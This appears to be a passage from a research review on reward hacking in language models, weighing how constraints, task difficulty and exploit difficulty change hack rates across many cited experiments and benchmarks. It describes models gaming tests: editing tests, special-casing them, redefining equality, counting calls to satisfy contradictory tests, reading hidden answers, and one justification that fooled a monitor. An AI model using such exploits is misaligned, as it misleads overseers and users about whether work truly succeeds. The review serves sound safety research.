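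In a related experiment, Prime Intellect recorded how much the hidden reward varied between attempts at the same prompt. The variation peaked when the planted word appeared in 34% to 58% of responses, within two steps of the point where its frequency rose above 50% and stayed there. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p_e p_h, which is largest when both probabilities are one half. The same product sets the speed in the two-strategy equation.

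A low hack rate early in training is therefore weak evidence that a model won't start hacking later. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a probe-based score of how far a model had internalised its proxy reward. On average, the score crossed its warning threshold near step 124, and sustained hacking (defined as a quarter of attempts) began near step 164. Among checkpoints that still rarely hacked, a higher score predicted earlier hacking.

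### Making the exploit harder to use

If relative difficulty matters, making the exploit harder should have the opposite effect to making the task harder. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) varied the exploit's difficulty in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, a study on detecting hacks that a model's written reasoning conceals. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems whose prompts leaked the correct answer. In the easiest version, the prompt stated the answer directly. In the others, the model had to recover it through one, two or three steps of calculation, so that 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3. The problems were the same in every version, so solving them honestly was equally hard.

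With the direct hint, the model earned close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of calculation delayed this. But every version, including the one with the three-step hint, ended with a reward close to 1.

The two-strategy equation predicts the delay, because a model that has to decode the hint will use it successfully in fewer of its early attempts. The eventual convergence also fits, as long as decoding the hint still works better than solving the problem honestly. Wang and colleagues read the result as support for their hypothesis that a model hacks when the loophole is easier than the task. The experiment supports only half of that hypothesis, because three steps of simple arithmetic are probably still easier than most of the problems, so no version tests what happens when the loophole is harder than the task.

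The main experiment tracks reward rather than the hack rate, but high reward probably reflects use of the hint. In a companion test on a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained model failed when the team removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. The team selected hard training problems so that the model would explore the loophole, but they didn't train on an easy set for comparison.

### Making the task harder during training

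Few reinforcement-learning runs from 2025 and 2026 vary the difficulty of the intended task and also count exploits. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports one set of runs in which Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests more often when trained on harder problems. Prime Intellect's planted-word experiments are more relevant to the claim about constraints, because they keep the writing task fixed and change its requirements.

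The model had to write a short text that met several requirements, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. Part of its reward came from visible checks on these requirements and part from a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The researchers varied the number of checks and the rule for combining them into a score.

| Visible requirement | Visible reward | Steps until the hidden reward reached 50% |
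|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass only the easiest check | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| All checks, averaged | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven checks, averaged | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

With the same checks and hidden bonus, one version averaged the checks to set the visible reward, and the other gave that reward only if every check passed. The model almost never passed every check in the second version, and the exploit took over after 38 steps, compared with 58 when the checks were averaged.

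In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v". "Silver" breaks this rule, so the constraint made the exploit less rewarding, but hacking still increased. The researchers explain that so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rule also limited the visible reward, and once that stopped rising, the hidden bonus was the main thing left to improve. A constraint can therefore induce hacking even when it hinders the exploit, as long as it hinders the intended task more.

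The easy versions also led to faster hacking than the moderate ones, so hacking did not simply speed up with difficulty. GRPO's normalisation may explain this. If all eight responses pass an easy check and only one contains "silver", the bonus is the only difference between their rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so the response with "silver" gets an advantage of 2.65 however small the bonus is. This would not happen in the coding task, because the exploit and honest work both earn a reward of 1 there, and a group in which every response succeeds has no reward differences to reinforce.

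That is also the main reason to be cautious about these results. A response can contain "silver" and still meet most of the requirements, whereas a lookup table replaces the function the designer wanted. Each condition also has only a single reported figure, with no spread across repeated runs, and some conditions differ only slightly.

A constraint could also induce hacking by raising p_e, without necessarily making the task harder. When Prime Intellect told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, the exploit took off at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. The researchers suggest that naming the topic, even to prohibit it, made related words more likely, which would have raised p_e.

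### When training rarely finds the exploit

Other researchers have had trouble getting models to hack at all. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which it built to study how hacking emerges. Each type has its own flawed checker, and the problem descriptions contain clues to the flaw, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. The researchers trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, and tried single attempts, second attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

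Even the slow rise in the example run overstates the hacking. EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the reward from the flawed checker and the reward from a secure one. That gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts whose bugs the flawed checker had missed.

A model's ability to find exploits doesn't seem to explain how often it uses them unasked. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. In terms of the two-strategy model, Qwen could carry out the exploit but had a low p_e.

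EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. The variety of exploits may be part of the reason, since a trick that works on one checker often fails on the next. Deng and colleagues used a single loophole in each of their environments, and Qwen 3 models learned to hack in them. But the two projects differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause.

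The Countdown-Code experiments give better evidence that the starting frequency matters. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning on the number puzzle, where each could edit both the puzzle and its test. Only two learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzle, even though the loophole was available throughout.

The team then took the models that had resisted hacking, fine-tuned them on 15,599 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B now reached hack rates of 80% to 90%. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout the same training run. In a separate test with 2,000 examples,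 models started to hack later when 5% of the examples cheated than when 10% or 20% did.

Khalifa and colleagues did not vary the puzzles' difficulty during training, so these runs don't test whether a constraint induces hacking. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution, so a constraint that made the puzzles harder could lead to more cheating in the example solutions. A model trained on those solutions would then start reinforcement learning with a higher p_e.

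In the two models that hacked without fine-tuning, hacking began as the true reward levelled off. This is what we would expect from the GRPO example if honest learning had stalled first. But hacking could instead have caused the true reward to level off, because a model that uses more of its attempts on exploits has fewer left to solve the puzzle.

One result from Khalifa and colleagues goes against the idea that harder tasks bring more hacking. They trained three models on Countdown-Code, then tested them on two sets of programming problems and counted the share of passing solutions that cheated. On HumanEval, the easier set, the rates were 38%, 41% and 17%. On the harder LeetCode problems, they were 14%, 10% and 10%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the harder problems were also harder to hack. However, the tests were run after training, and the two datasets differ in more than difficulty.

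## Experiments that make the task harder and count exploits

A fairer test than comparing HumanEval with LeetCode would make the intended task harder while keeping the available exploits the same. Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to do this, and in both, models generally used exploits more often on the harder versions. Studies that compare naturally easy and hard tasks give more mixed results.

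All of these experiments test finished models. None of them trains a model under a constraint.

### Standard and hard versions of the same task

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives a model a shell, a Python interpreter, a folder of files and 15 minutes to finish a task. It has four families of tasks, each with six steps: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a slow program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring.

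Thaman scores correct answers and exploits separately. A grader that the model can't access recomputes the answers, and he uses fixed rules to search each run's log for signs of an exploit, such as reading the grader's files or editing a benchmark script. He checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. He found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

Every step has a standard and a hard version. The hard version combines tighter limits with extra work, and the median successful honest run takes 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard versions.

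| Model | Hack rate, standard | Hack rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
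| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The average exploit rate across the models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Models with the highest rates on standard tasks had the largest increases in percentage points, but those that rarely cheated on standard tasks often had larger proportional increases. DeepSeek-V3's rate, for example, rose more than sixfold, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose by 60%. Thaman concludes that training for safety and helpfulness suppresses exploits only while honest solutions remain manageable.

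The overall increase is unlikely to be chance. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, gives a p-value below 0.0001 for all the models combined. A sign test uses only the direction of each change. If each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise about once in 8,000 tries. But the models all faced the same hard tasks, so a single peculiarity of those tasks could have raised every rate.

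The results for individual models are weaker. Thaman notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from zero to 1.8% is not significant on its own. His confidence interval for a model with no exploits extends to 1.3%, which implies roughly 280 scored runs. He gives no sample size for the hard versions, but if it was similar, 1.8% would be about five runs with exploits.

Longer runs, rather than a greater inclination to cheat, could also explain much of the average increase. Suppose a model has a small, fixed chance of finding and using an exploit at each tool call. Going from 12 calls to 23 would then raise an average rate of 4.6% to about 8.6%, close to the observed 9.2%. The same calculation predicts 21.4% for o3, above its actual 19.6%, but only 1.7% for GPT-4o, which reached 4.1%. The other three models with standard rates between 0.5% and 1% also exceeded the prediction. So run length may account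 for the increase in the models that cheat most, but probably not in those that rarely cheat.

The hard versions also mix constraints, such as tighter budgets, with added work, such as larger datasets and decoys. The decoys may have made exploits easier to find. Thaman describes the available exploits as unchanged, but his security policy lists decoys among the materials an agent should not be able to use. Without versions that change one feature at a time, the benchmark can't show how much of the increase comes from the constraints.

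Time limits may matter. In one run of the data pipeline, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker and saw that it never loaded the trained model. It then invented the performance figures and submitted an empty model file. According to Thaman, the model prioritized a valid submission "given time constraints" in its reasoning. A constraint might induce an exploit this way, but a model's stated reason isn't always its real one, and the longer reasoning excerpts in Thaman's appendix are reconstructions.

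The program-optimisation tasks, which include a step with a strict memory cap, had the highest hack rates of the four families. In these tasks, o3 used exploits 14.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% on the data pipeline. But the tasks also require the model to improve a measured speed, sometimes with access to the benchmark script, so the memory cap may not be the cause.

### Longer chains and a hardened environment

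Thaman also linked the steps into chains, where each step needs the output of the one before. Hack rates were low for chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. They jumped at five, then levelled off or fell slightly. In each task family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see. Thaman attributes the jump to this, because the model can no longer verify its own work.

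The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a jump is weak. Each model attempted five chains of each length, for a total of 65 per length. The average hack rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five chains. Rates also rose with length in chains made from much smaller tasks, reaching 2.3% at length five. Those tasks don't follow the six-step pattern, so length itself may raise the rate, since each extra step is another opportunity to cheat.

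In a separate experiment, Thaman made the exploits harder instead of the tasks. He added four protections and measured the hack rate with each one alone and with all four together.

| Protection | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the steps | 5.2% |
| Checks that the model really performed each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
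| Separate grader, protected files and strict output formats | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The full set of protections cut the hack rate by 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 6.6). The share of correct answers hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The hack rate without them is higher than the 4.6% average for the standard tasks, so this comparison probably uses a different mix of runs.

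Strict output formats appear both among these protections and in the hard versions of the tasks. Hacking increased in the hard versions, where the formats came with extra work, and decreased in the hardened environment, where they came with controls on the exploits. The same kind of constraint can therefore accompany either an increase or a decrease in hacking, as one would expect from the comparison of shadow prices. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of the formats themselves.

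### Fewer guesses and taller towers

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varies one feature at a time in three puzzle games. It makes Wordle harder by imposing a constraint, and the other two games by requiring more work.

| Game | Easiest level | Hardest level | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 6 guesses | 2 guesses | Tighter budget |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 disks | 7 disks | More work |
| 15-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 5 random moves from the start | 50 random moves from the start | More work |

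The researchers tested GPT-5-Codex, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five levels of each game. They report that the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. But each model played only ten games per level, so a single game changes its rate by ten percentage points. When the true rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 16 points. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than the difference between any two levels.

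Cutting the number of guesses in Wordle affects honest play much more than it affects exploits. Looking through the files doesn't use up guesses, so a model can find the hidden answer there and needs only one guess to enter it. The game also has a bug that completes a short guess with letters from the secret word. Using the bug takes one guess, which still leaves one for the answer at the hardest level.

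In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro had one guess left and nine possible words, so an honest guess had an 11% chance of winning if the words were equally likely. The model decided against using the bug because doing so would break the rules, but it also started looking into where the game stored the secret word.

A higher hack rate in Wordle can't be due to longer games, because fewer guesses make the games shorter. This avoids a weakness of Thaman's comparison, in which the harder tasks also took more steps. A model might still spend more time looking through files before each guess, but that would be a response to the constraint.

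Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi can widen the gap between honest play and cheating, much as adding a constraint can. The shortest legal solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. A planted bug allows a larger disk to sit on a smaller one, so a player can unstack the smaller disks onto the spare peg, move the largest, and restack the rest. That takes 5 moves with three disks and 13 with seven, so the exploit saves 2 moves at the easiest level and 114 at the hardest.

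The distinction between constraints and added work also depends on whether the turn limit is fixed. Games end when the model reaches this limit. If it doesn't grow with the number of disks, adding disks leaves fewer spare turns, much as lowering the limit would.

### Harder exploits, higher stakes and more time

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also varied how hard it was to cheat at Wordle. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where to find the answer. At later levels, the answer was deeper in the folders, and at the last level it was encrypted. Hack rates fell as the exploit became harder. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer every time when the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it.

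This result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a model takes longer to learn an exploit in training when the leaked answer is harder to decode. The result is stronger evidence for the later levels than for the first, because telling a model where the answer is could sound like permission to read it.

Raising the stakes in the prompt barely changed hack rates, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure. One prompt told the model only to win, another promised rewards and threatened punishment, and a third said another model would replace it if it lost or played too slowly. The two higher-stakes prompts also asked for a quick win in few turns, so asking for speed didn't noticeably increase hacking either. Unlike reducing the number of guesses, these prompts don't make the game harder to win honestly.

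Instructions about the rules had a larger effect. Telling models to follow the rules lowered the hack rate, and explicitly forbidding hacks lowered it further, though not to zero.

In another experiment, models played ten Wordle games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often played several games before first using the hidden answer, but almost always used it again after that. This supports the concern that longer tasks may produce more exploits partly because models have more time to find them.

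Hack rates also depend heavily on which exploit is available. In the wider benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a hidden solution in 1.8% of three-game sessions but exploited a planted bug in 36%. Some of these cases may not be real hacks. The software counts any read of the hidden solution as a hack, even though the standard prompt doesn't forbid looking at other files. A weaker model may also trigger a bug by accident.

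### Coding tasks that differ in difficulty

Puzzle games with planted answers are artificial, so ordinary programming work is a useful comparison. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight coding models 20 repair tasks from three large software projects: the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM. Each model attempted every task three times. Gui removed later versions of the code, which might contain the official repair, and blocked internet access. Since the models couldn't obtain the finished repair, the study counts attempts to cheat, not successes.

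At least one model tried to find the repair on 18 of the 20 tasks. The two exceptions were very simple: correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label to an image format. By contrast, seven of the eight models tried to find the repair for a problem with LLVM's debugging output.

Gui concludes that difficulty triggers these attempts, but he infers difficulty from how much a task's reward varies between runs. The email task scored 0.642 on this measure and the LLVM task scored 1.025. The measure is imperfect because rewards vary as little on a task that models always fail as on one they always solve. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as how likely a model is to remember the official repair from its training data.

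The order of events within a run gives some further support. Gui reports that models typically started honestly and began searching the project's history when they got stuck. But on an FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3-Flash first recalled that a repair existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it checked the connection, looked for later versions of the code, and finally worked out the repair itself.

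Difficulty did not have this effect on every model. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, made no clear attempt to cheat on any of the same tasks. It searched the installed packages once while repairing a build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

All the runs were read-only, so models could inspect the code but not change it. Without matching runs that allowed changes, there is no way to tell whether this constraint increased the attempts.

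METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an older set of counts. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI models, tested an early version of o3 on two collections of tasks: HCAST, which covers a wide range of software work, and RE-Bench, which covers AI research and engineering. Kokotajlo (2025) reproduces the results by task in *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models*.

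| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a language-model training script | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Build a system that solves programming problems in Rust | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Speed up a GPU program | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| All RE-Bench tasks | 39 of 128 | 30% |
| Hide data in a list of numbers | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| Recover a file | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| All HCAST tasks | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% |

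The hack rate was about 40 times higher on RE-Bench than on HCAST. METR mentions greater difficulty as a possible reason, but notes that models could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench and that the two collections used different supporting software. Seeing the scoring function makes an exploit easier to find, so the collections differ in how easy they are to exploit as well as in difficulty.

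Tasks that restrict the permitted methods would be more relevant to constraints, but the counts provide little evidence about them. In the file-recovery task, o3's exploit was ignoring the supplied C code and writing in Python. This suggests that the restriction on methods was part of the difficulty, but there were only six runs, and no version of the task allowed Python for comparison. Breaking the restriction is also different from meeting it while cheating on the main task.

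METR's totals exclude the clearest case, an RE-Bench task that permits only a small set of operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Models often used forbidden operations and frequently got very high scores, because the scoring program didn't catch every violation. METR left the task out because it couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the rule to score higher or had forgotten it.

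METR also tried adding a restriction through the prompt. In the training-script task, o3 planned to hack in 16 of 20 first responses. With an added instruction to use only methods that the designer probably intended, it planned to hack in 19 of 20. The instruction didn't help much, but a difference of three responses could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that it increased hacking.

### Easier problems and larger budgets can bring more exploits

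Harder tasks do not always produce more exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, including one with easy programming problems and one with hard problems. In both, the researchers altered one test to expect a wrong answer and counted a program as an exploit if it passed every test. The setting with easy problems had one of the three highest average exploit rates, while the setting with hard problems ranked below the top three.

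One possible reason is that the exploit still requires much of the work of solving the problem. A model that can solve it properly can then add a special case for the faulty test, but a model that can't also has to find a way to pass all the other tests. Khalifa and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the lower hack rates on LeetCode. Making the task harder should increase hacking only if the exploit remains relatively easy.

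Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested a budget constraint directly by varying how much reasoning a model could do. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low setting allowed 2,480 tokens and the high setting allowed 16,000. All six models used exploits more often at the high setting, so tightening this budget reduced hacking on average, though the error bars overlapped for three of the models.

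The effect also varied between tasks. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploits. With reasoning turned off, both Claude models hacked at least as often as at any other reasoning level. Reducing reasoning moderately may therefore have the opposite effect from turning it off.

These results fit the relative-difficulty account, because planning an exploit can also take reasoning. A smaller budget may keep a model from noticing a loophole just as easily as it keeps the model from finding a correct solution. But the account would be hard to refute if researchers decided only after seeing the results whether a constraint had hindered the intended solution or the exploit more. A stronger test would measure how often honest attempts and deliberate exploits succeed under each budget, then use those rates to predict the change in hacking before running the main experiment.

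### From testing to training

Models get no reward for their scores on these benchmarks. METR points out that hacking during an evaluation is evidence that the model learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. In Gui's experiments, for example, the models kept searching for answers in an environment where searching never worked. He suggests that they learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, but he didn't examine their training.

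Some comparisons show that training changes how often models hack. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning directly from the base model. R1-Zero's hack rate on Thaman's standard tasks was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found relative increases in hacking of 32% to 170%.

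Neither comparison isolates the cause. V3 and R1-Zero differ in all of their later training, and some of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested before reinforcement learning weren't capable enough to carry out the exploits. More importantly for the claim about constraints, none of these comparisons varies a constraint during training.

To test that, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same problems with the same exploits available, add a constraint for only one copy, and then test both without it. If the constrained copy still hacked more, the constraint would have changed its policy. If the difference disappeared, the constraint would only have affected behaviour while in force. Prime Intellect's planted-word runs come closer to this design because they vary the requirements during training, but they don't include a test with the constraint removed.

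Tests of finished models can still help predict what training would do, since reinforcement learning can strengthen exploits only if some succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hack rate of 1.8% on hard tasks. At that rate, about one in seven groups of eight attempts would contain at least one exploit. Even a small increase from zero could therefore matter in training, if the model behaved there as it did in the test and the exploits earned a reward.

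## Requirements that cannot be met

When a requirement is so tight that no intended solution can pass, even the best honest attempt gets no reward. The model can still use an exploit, submit an honest attempt that fails, or report that the task can't be done. Researchers build such tasks deliberately to make hacking easy to count, since any program that passes must have cheated. Similar tasks also get into training by accident, for example when a problem has a wrong answer key.

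### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made ordinary coding problems impossible by changing their tests. They used hard problems from LiveCodeBench, which ask for a single function, and tasks from SWE-bench, which ask for repairs to real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4 altered each problem's tests in two ways, producing two impossible versions:

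- A *one-off* change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one. In one problem, the correct count of certain whole numbers between 10 and 20 is 2, but the changed test expects 3.
- A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different answer for the same input.

The instructions give the written specification priority over the tests and forbid changing the tests. Zhong and colleagues therefore count every pass as cheating, so the hack rate equals the pass rate.

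Each altered SWE-bench test file was run on the project with its official repair and again with no repair, and the change was dropped if either version passed. This check can't detect a broken test file, because a broken file fails both times. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained in environments that reward misbehaviour, later excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks because their test files were broken. Some of the files didn't compile. A model can pass a broken file only by changing it, and some of those changes may have repaired a real fault, so the SWE-bench hack rates are approximate.

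Cheating rates are still high on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues found four main methods of passing the tests. Models edited the tests or wrote special cases for them. They also redefined equality so that a value counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with. Finally, some wrote programs that counted how many times a test had called them and gave a different answer the second time, which satisfies two contradictory tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

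Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. This fits the view that hacking depends on how hard the intended solution is compared with the exploit, although it seems to contradict the idea that difficulty induces hacking. Honest work scores zero on all of these tasks, so making the original problem harder can't lower its score further, but it can make the exploit harder. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model may need to understand a large project before it can cheat on a task.

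### Instructions, access and a way to stop

To reduce cheating, Zhong and colleagues tested four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. In the loosest, they told the model to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unchanged. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and not to shape the code around the tests. In a separate experiment on SWE-bench, they also let the model end the run by submitting a set phrase to request human intervention.

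| Change, on conflicting tasks | Model | Hack rate before | Hack rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

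The stricter prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the single-function problems but had a much smaller effect on the software projects. The option to stop worked well on the projects for both OpenAI models and only slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests cut the hack rate to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. This stopped models from editing the tests, which particularly affected Claude Opus 4.1, but models could still write special cases or redefine equality.

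Averaged across the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the hack rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Raising the submission limit to help models solve tasks honestly can therefore also increase hacking.

Cheating was harder to detect afterwards on the larger projects. As monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of successful cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's justification that code contradicting the specification was for "backward compatibility".

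### Whether a forced choice shows a preference

One objection to these experiments is that they reveal little about what a model prefers. If only an exploit can pass, a model that exploits the tests may be trying to do what it was asked, and might never cheat on a task it could solve properly. This is plausible under the loosest prompt, which asks for a program that follows the specification and passes every test, though no program can do both. A model that writes a special case breaks the specification but obeys the instructions to pass the tests and not to edit them. GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% suggests that most of its cheating on those problems depended on how it resolved the conflicting instructions.

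The objection is weaker when the model can report failure, because it then has an honest way to finish the run. With this option, GPT-5 still cheated on 9% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and o3 on 12%, so those cases are better evidence of a tendency to cheat than the original 54% and 49%.

The strict prompt had already told models to stop if the tests were wrong, but in the main experiments the software required them to complete a fixed number of turns. If a model stopped and explained the problem, the software returned another failed result and made it continue. The new option let the model end the task early. This may have helped partly by removing pressure to continue and partly by leaving fewer turns in which to cheat, but Zhong and colleagues' results don't separate the two effects.

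*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied 20,111 agents drawn from six frontier models. In every experiment, the instructions forbade agents from bypassing the tests or writing special cases for them, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made a faulty test pass therefore broke an explicit rule even though it was allowed to stop and explain why.

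Models often use exploits even when they could submit honest work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven models, including some from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hack rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Five of the models used the shortcuts more than half the time. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with it.

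*BAITBENCH* also shows that an impossible task doesn't always produce more hacking than one with something to learn. Its lowest hack rate, 16.3%, came from a classification task with no signal to learn, on which honest work presumably can't do better than guessing. Two other types of task had rates of 72.5% and 82.5%. The shortcuts differed between the tasks, so the exploit may just have been harder to find or less useful when there was no signal.

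The objection also matters less for training than for judging a finished model's character, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, whether or not the model had a choice.

### The "desperate" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Repeated failure may also change how a model works within a single run, before any training update. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They can find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept and measure how strongly it appears. They can also *steer* the model by adding the pattern to its activations or subtracting it.

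Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified activation patterns for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, then fed the stories back in and extracted a pattern for each one. They also tested the patterns on other text. For example, when a user reported taking higher doses of Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

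In one coding task, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After further failures, it noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used it to write a faster function that passed the tests but would give wrong sums for other lists.

The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It spiked when Claude considered cheating, then subsided once the shortcut passed. Without the time limit, the first solution would have been good enough, so the constraint clearly ruled out the intended solution and left an exploit. However, this is a single example, and the model had already finished training.

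To test whether the rise in the "desperate" pattern influenced the decision to cheat or was only a side effect of failure, Anthropic steered the model on similar tasks with impossible requirements. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased reward hacking, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it. Weakening "calm" increased cheating as much as strengthening "desperate" did, and Claude's text contained outbursts in capital letters. When "desperate" was strengthened, the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical in some cases, which a monitor that looks for signs of agitation in the text would miss.

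The "desperate" pattern also became active during a long coding session when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. This suggests that tight budgets can trigger the pattern before a task becomes impossible, although Anthropic doesn't report that Claude cheated in that session.

Anthropic calls the patterns "functional emotions" because their effects on behaviour partly resemble those of human emotions. It doesn't claim that Claude feels desperate, and these results don't show that it does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even the comparison with human emotions, because the patterns change a model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. This dispute doesn't affect the steering results, which concern only how the hack rate changes when the pattern changes.

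### Signs that a task is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a pattern tied to how the task was going instead of to an emotion. They studied Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. Each model wrote stories about 50 kinds of work, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup. The work went well in some stories and badly in others. The stories couldn't mention emotions or state how the work was going, and none involved hacking. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories gave a *task badness* direction for each model.

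To check the direction, the team showed the models a sentence stating how many times a fix had failed and how many seconds the last test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds.

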